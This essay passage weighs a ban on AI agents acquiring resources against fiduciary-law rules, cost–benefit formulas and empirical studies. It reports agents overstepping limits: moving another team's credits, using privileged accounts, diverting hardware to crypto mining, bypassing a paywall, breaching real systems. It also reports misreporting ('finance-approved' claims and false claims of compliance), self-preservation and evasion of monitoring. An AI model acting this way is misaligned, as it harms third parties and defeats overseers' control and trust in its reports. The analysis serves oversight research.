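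People may not read the mandate either. They could sign it the way some accept a website's terms and conditions, and the cryptographic signature would not show whether they had understood it. The default settings therefore matter a great deal. If the form starts at $50, one week and no access to other accounts, a careless user grants the agent very little. If it starts with full access and no end date, the same user may authorize the agent to hold a lot of power before it has done anything.

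### Small permissions that add up

A limit on each purchase does not limit the total. Suppose a company runs 200 agents and each can spend up to $50 at a time without asking. If each makes ten $50 purchases a day, together they spend $100,000 a day without breaking the rule.

The company can fix this by capping the total for each agent and for all of them together, and by making permissions expire unless someone renews them. The caps have to include whatever an agent obtains through others. Otherwise, an agent could split a $500 purchase among ten subagents. The delegation rules in Warner's draft and the new Model Spec help, but neither document limits the total.

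Access adds up in a less obvious way when two permissions together let an agent do something that neither allows alone. A user might let an agent read their email to arrange travel, and separately let it log in to their bank to check a balance. The user has not authorised transfers, but if the bank confirms them by emailing a code, the agent can make one. Information can combine in the same way. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent could infer that a user is ill or in financial trouble from data gathered for unrelated tasks.

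A spending cap would catch neither of these. Someone has to look at everything the agent holds at one time and work out what it could do with the combination. This is harder to automate than a spending limit, and an individual principal can do only part of it. If a company's agents work for a million customers, each customer can see only their own mandate, which may give the agents very little. Only the company, or a regulator with access to its records, could find out how much the agents control in total.

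## Whether equity's reasons for penalising the honest apply to AI agents

Equity's strict rules and a ban on AI agents acquiring resources both address the problem that good and bad conduct can look alike. But the ban would work differently and would burden different people.

### Who pays for the rule

When a court orders an honest trustee to hand over a £10,000 profit, the beneficiary gets the money, so nothing is lost except legal costs. In *Rukhadze*, the UK Supreme Court accepted that principals often receive gains the fiduciary could never have obtained for them. Lord Briggs called this the "necessary price to pay" for strict enforcement.

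A ban on acquiring resources does not transfer money to anyone. If an overly broad ban stops an agent from renting the servers it needs for a job worth $2,000, the principal, whom the ban is meant to protect, loses $2,000 and nobody gains it.

Langbein thinks equity also causes a hidden loss of this kind, by deterring useful deals. But a trustee can usually ask for consent, and most of the work of running a trust involves no private profit. Under a complete ban on acquiring resources, a loyal AI agent would lose value for its principal on every task that needed a new resource.

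The objection that equity's rule is unfair to honest people matters less for AI agents. Boardman made the trust richer and still had to account for his profit, which seems harsh. An agent forbidden to rent a server suffers no injustice, at least if today's agents have no interests of their own. A supporter of the ban therefore has to show only that it prevents enough harm to outweigh the useful work it stops, without also having to justify treating an innocent person harshly.

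### Threats and prevention

Equity usually acts after the event, but Lord Briggs explained that the profit rule is meant to keep fiduciaries out of conflicting activities, or make them ask for consent first. If the principal refuses, the fiduciary can resign and wait until a new venture would not derive from their old position.

He based the rule on human temptation, and the threat of losing the money works only on someone who wants to keep it. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that agency law uses a human agent's self-interest to enforce loyalty. An AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability cannot deter it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that sanctions work on people through their bodies, assets and feelings, and that punishing an AI agent has no demonstrated effect on what it does next.

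*Agents Aren't Agents*, a conference submission, argues that an agent can need a strict rule even if it has no self-interest. A model may feel no temptation, but the companies that train and host it impose their own rules alongside the user's instructions, so its loyalty is divided.

An agent can also mistakenly take resources it isn't allowed to have. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that started background processes with nothing to make them stop. When asked in the abstract, it could identify the risk to computing resources, but it did nothing about the processes it had already started.

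*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared threats with prevention in a simulated town where every agent ran on a Grok model. The agents could punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. When software checked each action and blocked crimes before they took effect, none occurred. When agents could instead report crimes and have offenders sanctioned, the sanctions did not change the offenders' behaviour. In one of the studies, a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

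This is only modest evidence that sanctions fail. The experiment used one model, the main offender's prompt encouraged conflict, and the researchers had helped design the system they were testing. The software also blocked only clearly harmful acts and was never required to refuse a legitimate purchase, so the experiment supports prevention but not a ban that also covers harmless acts.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of sanctions. It argues that training on long tasks seems to make models both able and inclined to pursue goals, so the threat of losing resources could influence them, as Salib and Goldstein also believe. It proposes giving AI systems a lasting legal identity so that courts could hold them liable.

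But *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that a penalised agent might copy itself and get new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company can start another to escape its debts.

If sanctions come to work on AI agents, the case for a ban gets weaker. But an agent has to hold resources before anyone can threaten to take them, and a complete ban would prevent it from holding any. One alternative in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* is to require registered capital or insurance for each agent. Victims could then get compensation even if the agent did not care about losing money.

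### Kolt on incentives, monitoring and enforcement

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt considers three ways to control human agents: incentives before they start, monitoring while they work and enforcement afterwards. He expects difficulties with all three when the agent is an AI system.

Bonuses and fines work on people who want money, and an AI agent does not want money by default. A developer could train an agent to care about its own finances, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Incentives may also address the wrong problem, because AI agents often fail through lack of competence. For example, a fine does not help a customer service agent understand its company's policies.

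Monitoring is expensive when agents work faster than people can follow. Some of their work, such as business decisions for an online shop, is also hard to judge even with a full record. *How to Count AIs* warns that monitoring every decision could cancel out the value of using an agent. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but Kolt notes that they are open to the same risks. He also sees an advantage over monitoring people, because developers can make agents keep detailed records automatically and run experiments on them that would be impossible with humans.

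Enforcement usually means dismissing the agent, imposing a legal penalty or damaging its reputation. Dismissal may be disruptive if important work depends on the agent, and impossible if the agent can resist being shut down. Legal penalties and a damaged reputation may not deter it. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) adds that developers may be reluctant to build in sanctions that could cost them business.

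He also discusses an alternative based on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: designing agents that accept the law as a standard for their own conduct and follow it even when they face no sanction. But it would be hard to tell whether an agent had accepted the law or had only learned to behave well when tested.

These arguments do not all support a ban. If threats don't work, it makes sense to prevent the act instead. But a ban needs monitoring too, and nobody will notice an agent breaking it if they can't follow what the agent does. If an agent can resist shutdown, there is good reason to prevent dangerous acquisitions early, but that agent may also be able to get around the ban.

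Kolt's account therefore supports limits that software enforces without the agent's cooperation. It gives less support to a ban that exists only in training or in a statute, and does not show that the limits should cover every acquisition. Kolt does not propose a ban. He recommends better visibility into what agents do and clearer liability. He also suggests a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty as a possible rule, which is closer to Langbein's approach.

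Cheong and colleagues argue that for AI agents, a duty of loyalty becomes a design specification that developers have to write in advance. A court can decide afterwards whether a trustee acted reasonably, but a developer has to anticipate the situation. A complete ban is attractive partly because it is easy to specify.

### One model, many copies

A trustee who misreads a trust document usually harms only that trust, but an error in a model can recur in every copy. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt warns that agents that draft and interpret laws could behave in highly correlated ways if they are built on the same few models. The same could happen with agents that acquire resources.

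Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance of taking an illicit position this month. If the chances are independent, about 100 agents will do it. If the risk comes entirely from one flaw they all share, there is a 1% chance that all 10,000 will. The expected number is 100 in both cases, but a security team that can handle 100 incidents may be unable to handle 10,000. Shared flaws therefore strengthen the case for prevention.

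Faults in AI agents are also easier to fix, because a developer can correct every copy it controls with one update. Copies also don't always behave alike. Cheong and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 14 leading agents often failed to repeat their own successes on the same task. The behaviour of copies is probably somewhere between identical and unrelated.

A mistake in the ban would recur in the same way. If a developer trained a model to refuse all extra computing power, every customer who used the model would lose the work that requires it. Customers may have no way to relax a rule that has been trained into a model, whereas a settlor can relax equity's strict rule for a single trust.

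### The trade as an inequality

A simple formula can compare the harm a ban prevents with the useful work it stops. In the formula, a disloyal acquisition is one that gives the agent an illicit position, whatever the cause, and every other acquisition is loyal. The letters *q* and *d* have different meanings here from those in the earlier calculations about penalties:

- *q* is the share of acquisitions that are disloyal.
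- *d* is the chance that someone catches and undoes a disloyal acquisition before it does harm.
- *h* is the harm from a disloyal acquisition that nobody catches in time.
- *b* is the value of a loyal acquisition to the principal.
- *c* is the chance that the ban stops a disloyal acquisition.

The ban is worth its cost when

*c* × *q* × (1 − *d*) × *h* > (1 − *q*) × *b*

The left side is the average harm the ban prevents per acquisition, and the right side is the average value it destroys, assuming loyal agents always obey it.

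Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of acquisitions are disloyal, half of those are caught in time, each uncaught one does $1,000,000 of harm, and each loyal one is worth $2,000. Without a ban, the expected harm is 0.01 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $5,000 per acquisition. A fully effective ban prevents all of that harm and costs 0.99 × $2,000 = $1,980 per acquisition, so it is worth having.

If the ban stops only 30% of disloyal acquisitions, it saves $1,500 but still costs $1,980, leaving people $480 worse off per acquisition than with no ban. With these numbers, the ban has to stop about 40% of disloyal acquisitions to break even.

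The result also depends on the other quantities. Even a perfect ban would do more harm than good if people could catch and undo more than about 80% of disloyal acquisitions in time, or if fewer than about 0.4% of acquisitions were disloyal.

### Why loyal agents are easier to stop

A ban reduces useful work most reliably when agents obey it, and loyal agents are the most likely to obey. An agent that uses another team's login without authorisation is already ignoring one rule, so a second rule against acquiring anything may make little difference. But an agent that would have asked for more quota, received it and given it back will stop asking. The ban then costs the full $1,980 even if *c* is low.

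Equity has a similar problem, because a careful trustee will avoid a doubtful deal while an embezzler hides one. But a court that catches the embezzler can still take the profit.

Software permissions work better than instructions because they restrict disloyal agents as well as loyal ones. But the acquisitions that permissions fail to block could be the most harmful.

For example, suppose that out of 100 disloyal acquisitions, 80 are unnecessary server rentals that do $10,000 of harm each, and 20 are password thefts that do $1,000,000 each. A ban that stops every rental but only two of the thefts prevents 82% of the acquisitions but only about 13% of the harm. Estimates of *c* therefore have to weight each acquisition by the harm it would do.

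A leaky ban can also help by making any acquisition that gets past it easier to notice. Suppose a ban stops only 30% of disloyal acquisitions but raises the chance of catching the rest in time from 50% to 80%. The expected harm falls from $5,000 to 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $1,400. The ban then saves $3,600, well above its cost. The basic formula leaves out this effect because it holds *d* constant.

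### Where the formula breaks down

The formula works best for frequent losses that someone can bear. A company that makes thousands of acquisitions can set its occasional losses against its savings, but not if one loss destroys the company. People also cannot learn from a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to change the rule. The risk of an irreversible mistake is another reason to wait, since a government can lift a ban next year but may never be able to recall copies of an agent that have spread to other people's computers.

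The principal may also use too low a value for *h*. A company worth $50 million that causes $1 billion of harm can lose only the $50 million, and other people bear the rest. If the company counts only its own losses, its figure for *h* will be twenty times too small. Regulators therefore have a reason to set some limits even where principals don't want them.

The share of disloyal acquisitions is hard to measure if it is small. Suppose a developer checks 300 random acquisitions and finds none that are disloyal. The true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no disloyal acquisitions about one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below the 0.4% break-even point, the developer would need about 750 checks that find none. If reviewers recognise only half of the disloyal acquisitions they see, the developer would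 need about 1,500. The rate might also be different in a new version of the model, and it might be higher outside tests if the agent behaves better when it detects one.

The formula also treats each acquisition separately. Suppose 500 companies use agents built on the same model, and all the agents predict a shortage of computing power next week. Each reserves some spare capacity, as its principal would want. Together they cause the shortage, and a hospital cannot get the computing it needs. The formula still counts all 500 reservations as loyal and therefore as benefits. Someone would have to assess the reservations as a group, and a limit on the total might work better than a ban on each one.

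### What each view has to assume

Supporters of a strict ban have to assume that *q* × *h* is large, that few disloyal acquisitions get caught in time, and that the ban would stop enough of the harmful ones. They must also think that loyal acquisitions are worth little by comparison, or that a possible catastrophe makes the average misleading. Passing this test is not enough to justify the ban, because the formula compares it only with having no ban. A narrower rule might prevent most of the harm and allow more useful work.

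The case for judging each acquisition on its merits depends on *d* being high. In the example, reviewers would have to catch and undo about four in five disloyal acquisitions before a perfect ban stopped being worthwhile, and more once the cost of the reviews is included. That rate is more realistic for rented servers than for copied passwords.

If agents may acquire things only for their principal, how well the rule works depends on when the harm happens. It works well if most of the harm comes from agents keeping things, because the principal can take them back. But suppose $900,000 of the $1,000,000 harm happens while the agent is still working. Taking the resource back at the end prevents only the remaining $100,000, which leaves an expected harm of $4,500 per acquisition. A perfect ban would still be worth its cost. Requiring agents to register what they acquire could help by raising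 *d*, since unregistered items would be suspicious.

Limits set in advance depend on whether the principal can tell most useful acquisitions from most harmful ones before the work begins. Suppose the limits allow 90% of the value of loyal acquisitions and stop 60% of the harm from disloyal ones. They prevent $3,000 of harm and lose $198 of value, for a net gain of $2,802 per acquisition, before counting the time spent writing them and answering requests. A ban that also stopped 60% of the harm would gain only $1,020. A perfect ban would gain $3,020, slightly more than the limits, so the choice depends heavily on how close to perfect a real ban could be.

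## How often agents take resources they were not given

In the earlier example, even a perfect ban on acquiring resources did more harm than good if fewer than about 0.4% of acquisitions were disloyal. Evidence on the true share comes from a theory about what agents tend to want, experiments in simulated workplaces, and incidents that AI companies have reported.

### What instrumental convergence predicts

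Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the thesis of instrumental convergence. If they are right, we could predict that an agent will seek resources even if we knew nothing about its goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, expresses this mathematically. He considers an agent with random goals, meaning it is as likely to value one outcome as another. The agent always picks the option that best serves its goals. An option gives the agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of outcomes, or bring them about more reliably.

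Suppose such an agent must choose between a $100 budget, which will buy either A or B, and a $200 budget, which will buy A, B or C. It can buy only one thing and doesn't care about leftover money. One time in three its favourite is C, so it takes the larger budget. Otherwise the two budgets are equally good and it picks one at random. Overall it takes the larger budget two times in three. Tarsney proves more generally that an agent with random goals will probably, but not certainly, choose an option that includes everything another offers and something more.

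The prediction is stronger for a resource that helps with every goal. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of getting whatever it wants, and extra servers would raise this to 90%. Tarsney shows that practically every such agent would take the servers, and would accept some risk to get them. An agent that cares only about its favourite outcome, and would get nothing if caught, would still take them if the chance of being caught was below about 11%.

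Tarsney thinks that money, energy and computing power roughly fit this description, but he doubts that the theory predicts much in practice. Most real choices involve trade-offs. For example, money spent on servers cannot also buy data. He proves that in some choices, an agent's options can't be ranked by power without knowing something about its goals. He expects the theory to predict best for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which an agent that reprocesses sales records does not have.

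The theory also applies to loyal agents, because finishing the principal's task is a goal too. That goal gives agents a reason to request more quota, but also a reason to use someone else's account. The theory doesn't predict how many agents will do each.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that supporters of instrumental convergence often move too quickly from claiming that power would be useful to agents to claiming that agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent that cares about its principal's rules as well as its task might likewise leave other teams' accounts alone.

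Tarsney's model can represent an agent like this, because "finished honestly" and "finished by theft" can be different outcomes in it. But an agent with random goals is as likely to prefer the second outcome as the first, and Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about trained agents from agents with random goals.

Thorstad makes this point against a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They reassign an agent's values among the possible outcomes in every possible way and show that most of the resulting agents would keep their options open. Thorstad gives the example of a man who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the two values were swapped, but we learn little from that about what he will do, because he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values. Training may make bad values unlikely in AI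 agents too, though less reliably.

The theorem also implies that most agents would avoid being shut down, since shutdown is a single state with no options after it. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose Dreamland. So either there is an easy way to make agents harmless, or the number of options an action leaves open is a poor guide to whether agents will take it.

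Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. His arguments weaken the case for a ban when that case rests on this possibility. They are less effective against the concern that agents will commit ordinary theft, since he accepts that most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power.

Some of his evidence is also weak. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But an agent's answers may not match its actions, as Cheong and colleagues' example of runaway background processes shows.

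### Seven jobs with a shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested what agents do when taking something would help them finish a job. Each of its seven simulated office jobs had an official procedure and a shortcut that the agents' instructions did not mention. The agents worked on a small computer system with policy documents, logs and tools.

In the budget task, a team is short of cloud credits, and service to its customers will soon slow down. The agent is supposed to scale down the team's own services, request an extension and record the decision. The shortcut is to move credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

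In the quota task, the agent has to submit an AI training job before a deadline. The job runs on GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. The agent should use the account it was given and request more quota or higher priority if necessary. An agent that takes the shortcut submits the job from a different account with greater privileges, much like the agent that reprocessed sales records on another team's account.

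In the other five tasks, the shortcuts are drawing on a restricted reserve to pass an audit, overriding a maintenance stop, switching off cost controls, preventing a machine from shutting down, and keeping hidden notes for later sessions. Several of these have little to do with acquiring resources, so the overall results do not measure theft alone.

Ten models each did every task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs. Software scored most runs by checking what had changed on the system, so those scores did not depend on what the agent reported.

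The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 57 of the 86. They took it in about 17% of their runs, compared with 2.2% for the other eight models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it, but each had only 168 runs. A model that takes the shortcut 1.8% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of never taking it in that many runs.

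The results also varied by task. The budget, maintenance and machine-shutdown tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases. The quota task and the three others produced the remaining 13 in 960 runs.

### What changed the rate

In the baseline, the rules forbade the shortcut and the official route was open. Seven conditions each changed something about this setup. The table gives the number of cases in each condition, derived from the differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

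| Condition | Cases in 210 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 1.9% |
| With monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Vague policy | 14 | 6.7% |
| Critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| Critical stakes and existential language | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, raising the number of cases from 4 to 37. A vague policy added 4.8 percentage points and permission added 6.2. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference.

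The 18 cases in the two permitted conditions broke no rule, because moving 500 credits is illicit only when the agent lacks permission. Excluding those conditions leaves 68 cases in 1,260 runs, or 5.4%. Of these, 14 happened under the vague policy, where it is debatable whether the agent broke a rule. Excluding the runs under that policy as well leaves 54 clear violations in 1,050 runs, or 5.1%.

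The best evidence for instrumental convergence comes from the two conditions in which agents had permission to take the shortcut. They took it 17 times when it helped with the task and only once when it didn't, so they seem to have taken it because it was useful. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that this does not establish the wider thesis about agents with many different goals.

How often a company would see this behaviour depends partly on how often its official procedures fail. When the shortcut was clearly forbidden and the official route was open, agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2%. The overall rate would be about 2.2% if official routes failed in one job in a hundred, and about 5.1% if they failed in one job in five. Both figures assume that every job offers a tempting shortcut, which most real jobs probably do not.

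### Agents that tried the official route first

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had three AI models read the records of all 86 cases. In 83, the records indicated that the agent had taken a shortcut to complete the task. Two of the other three were apparently scoring errors, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed the official procedure. In 74 of the 83 shortcut cases, the agent tried the official route first. In 69 of those 83, it had already opened the policy or another document that set out the limits.

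In two runs of the budget task, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, responded differently to the same shortfall. Each scaled down its own team's services but was still 500 credits short. Service would slow down in six hours, and an extension would take 72 hours to process. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the accounts later.

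GLM-5.1 at least disclosed the transfer. In another run, Gemini 3 Flash described its transfer as "finance-approved", although nobody in finance had approved it. A reviewer judging that acquisition on its merits would need to check with finance instead of relying on the agent's report. Even with permission to take the shortcut, Gemini 3.1 Pro in one run switched off the cost controls, restored them, and then falsely claimed that it had avoided bypassing them.

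These agents seem to take resources because they are too determined to finish a job, more than to gather power for later. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. That should reassure people who worry about a takeover, but it doesn't reduce the harm to the team that loses 500 credits.

### A way to report the obstacle

In a small follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran the two Gemini models again on the three tasks with the most cases, with the official route blocked. The agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. The researchers then tried three changes separately:

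- They reminded the agent to report obstacles and not to break policy to get around them.
- They stated the specific limit in the agent's instructions.
- They gave the agent an approved way to report the obstacle, which counted as completing the task.

Each change cut the number of cases to 4 in 18 runs. With so few runs, the true rate after each change could plausibly be from 9% to 45%. The researchers had also chosen the models and tasks with the most cases, so the changes might make less difference elsewhere.

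Gemini 3.1 Pro's cases fell from seven in nine runs to one or none, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell only from six to three or four. Nine of the 12 remaining cases were in the budget task. In one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro undid a transfer because the rules banned it, then classified the other team's credits as an internal resource and transferred them again.

The follow-up results support setting limits in advance rather than imposing a complete ban. Stating a limit had almost no drawback for the principal and still let agents request an extension. When agents had an approved way to report the obstacle, 14 of the 18 runs ended in an accepted report, which would let a person decide whether to release more credits. But agents still broke the rules in a few runs after each change, so a principal who could not tolerate even one unauthorised transfer would also have to block the transfer tool.

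### Why test results are hard to compare

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues compare their work with a March 2026 study by Hopman and colleagues, who tested agents in realistic scenarios involving resource acquisition, self-preservation and protection of the agent's goals. Hopman and colleagues also found low rates of these behaviors, but the rates changed greatly with short passages in the prompt that encouraged the agent to act more independently.

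Their study counted agents that covertly pursued misaligned goals of their own. It would probably not have counted GLM-5.1's transfer, which the agent made for its task and reported openly. Its low rate is therefore consistent with the 5.1% in the other study.

*SurvAIval* (2026) measures self-preservation, which appeared in 30% of runs when all eight kinds of pressure were high. Agents cited their own fate in 10% of runs and the task in 12%. They protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves, which suggests that what looks like self-preservation often has another cause.

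Lowering the stakes in *SurvAIval* reduced self-preservation by nine percentage points, while raising them in *Instrumental Choices* had no effect. "Stakes" may have different meanings in the two studies. Stakes may also matter more when an agent is already under other kinds of pressure.

### Incidents outside the simulations

Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported that ROME, an agent they were training, had diverted training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. The hardware was there to train a model, so this use was illicit by most of the six tests, including authorisation and need. It is closer to what supporters of a ban fear than a transfer of credits to keep customers' service running.

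Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less dramatic cases from its own testing and internal work. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world effects.

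The case closest to taking a resource involved election data. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that Claude obtained total vote counts from a dashboard whose owner normally charges for the data. Claude did not access or change any voter registration records. The owner lost a fee because Claude's user got the data without paying. A rule that everything an agent obtains belongs to its principal would not have protected the owner.

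In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to make up and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. They did not forbid it to submit forms. The model was under something close to an acquisition ban, but the ban did not prevent this harm.

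Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of the behaviours were what Anthropic calls "persistence": when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The same pattern appeared in *Instrumental Choices* when the official route was blocked.

Anthropic thinks clearer limits might have prevented some of the failures, according to a Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum (2026). But it expects people to keep giving agents ambiguous tasks, so it also relies on training and automated checks.

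In more serious incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in one case the model stopped when it realised that the account it had reached had nothing to do with the test. Axios concludes that the models were trying to complete their assigned tests, not pursuing goals of their own.

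Similarly, Anthropic did not believe that its Claude Mythos Preview model had dangerous coherent goals, but had seen it take misaligned actions to complete tasks. If most illicit positions arise this way, giving agents a good way to stop and ask may help more than looking for signs of hidden goals, though ROME is a reason not to rely only on agents asking.

### Late discovery and unknown totals

Claude sent the false tip on 18 July. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, and then found that their website had marked it as spam. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. This broad, temporary ban made sense because Anthropic did not know how much its monitoring was missing.

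Anthropic took even longer to find one of the cybersecurity incidents. It searched about 141,000 test records and reported three incidents in July. In August, while preparing records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, it noticed that the search had missed some tests with internet access. The records of those tests contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but the search could have missed incidents that its methods couldn't detect. Detection may also be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes them harder to oversee.

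These numbers cannot show how often agents take what they should not. Three incidents in 141,000 records is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The larger collection includes many records in which the model had no internet access and so could not have reached another company's system. Companies also decide what to search for and what to publish, so a company that searches more thoroughly may appear to have worse agents.

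The rate also depends on whether it is measured per completion or per task. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, which are single outputs from the model. A long task might take 1,000 completions. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and each completion were independent, about 9.5% of such tasks would include at least one case.

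The inequality uses the share of acquisitions that are disloyal, not a rate per completion or per task. To estimate that share, a developer would have to count the servers, accounts and data that agents obtained properly as well as those they took without approval. If an agent made two disloyal acquisitions and 1,000 approved ones, the share would be about 0.2%, below the break-even point in the earlier example. With only 100 approved acquisitions, it would be about 2%, well above that point.

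## How much useful work a broad ban prevents

A ban on acquiring resources prevents no useful work when an agent already has everything it needs. The $2,000 value of each loyal acquisition in the earlier inequality was invented. The real value ranges from almost nothing, for a spare server that saves ten minutes, to the full value of a job, when the job cannot start without the resource.

### Where a ban stops ordinary work

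Suppose a company asks an agent to run a small shop. Under a ban, the agent can study the market, choose products and work out prices, but it cannot order stock, so it has nothing to sell.

An agent that manages a cloud service can work for longer under the ban. It can restart failed programs, delete old files and switch off idle servers for months, and it gets stuck only when demand exceeds its existing capacity. In the budget task that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed, a complete ban would have stopped the agent from requesting an extension, even though the company's own procedure required the request.

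The housing charity's agent could have planned its rent study and read whatever was free online, but it would have stopped when it first needed to rent a server. If the charity had bought the servers and data in advance, the agent could have done most of the study before stopping at the forty towns with scanned records.

Under a strict ban, a shopping agent can compare phonographs and find one for $300, but the user has to pay for it. The user loses only the minute it takes to enter a card number. The ban does more harm if the user wants concert tickets that sell out within that minute.

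### Longer tasks run into a ban more often

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how difficult a task agents can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert takes to complete tasks at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

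The test may therefore be too easy to measure the best agents. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from METR, concludes that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work unsupervised. Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do worse on messier work. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

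METR's tasks are also self-contained, so an agent presumably has little reason to acquire anything during them. They measure what agents can do with the resources they are given, but not how often real work requires more.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to run short of something it needs. Suppose each hour of work has a 5% chance of requiring something the agent doesn't have. A ban would then affect about 10% of two-hour tasks and about 56% of 16-hour tasks. On this assumption, as agents improve and take on longer tasks, a ban affects a larger share of their work, even if the rule and the type of work stay the same.

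Some of the work a ban prevents would have been poor. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from a research organisation, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. The value of a loyal acquisition therefore has to reflect what the agent would actually have produced with it.

### A year with a simulated vending machine

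A ban's effect on useful work is easiest to see when the assigned task is to make money. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from Andon Labs, a company that studies AI-run businesses, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Its score is its bank balance at the end. The agent finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and even reliable ones may go out of business. The machine costs $2 a day, and the simulation ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

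A ban on acquisition forbids this task outright. An agent that couldn't buy stock would make no sales, so the daily fee would use up its $500 in 250 days. The simulation would end about eleven days later.

The best agents make a good profit when allowed to trade. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports an average final balance of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, the highest of the models compared. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, roughly four times as much.

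A later result shows how reluctance to buy can hurt an agent. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in a vending machine test in November 2026. The model knew it was being tested and remembered details from the paper about the test. It suspected that its suppliers were fake and that one supplier's closure was a trap. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices, and it also bargained weakly.

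Its caution was partly justified, because the test includes dishonest suppliers. The result suggests that a rule allowing only very small purchases could cost a shop a lot, even if the shop could still trade. But it doesn't separate the profit lost to small orders from the profit lost to weak bargaining.

### Lies and price-fixing in the same test

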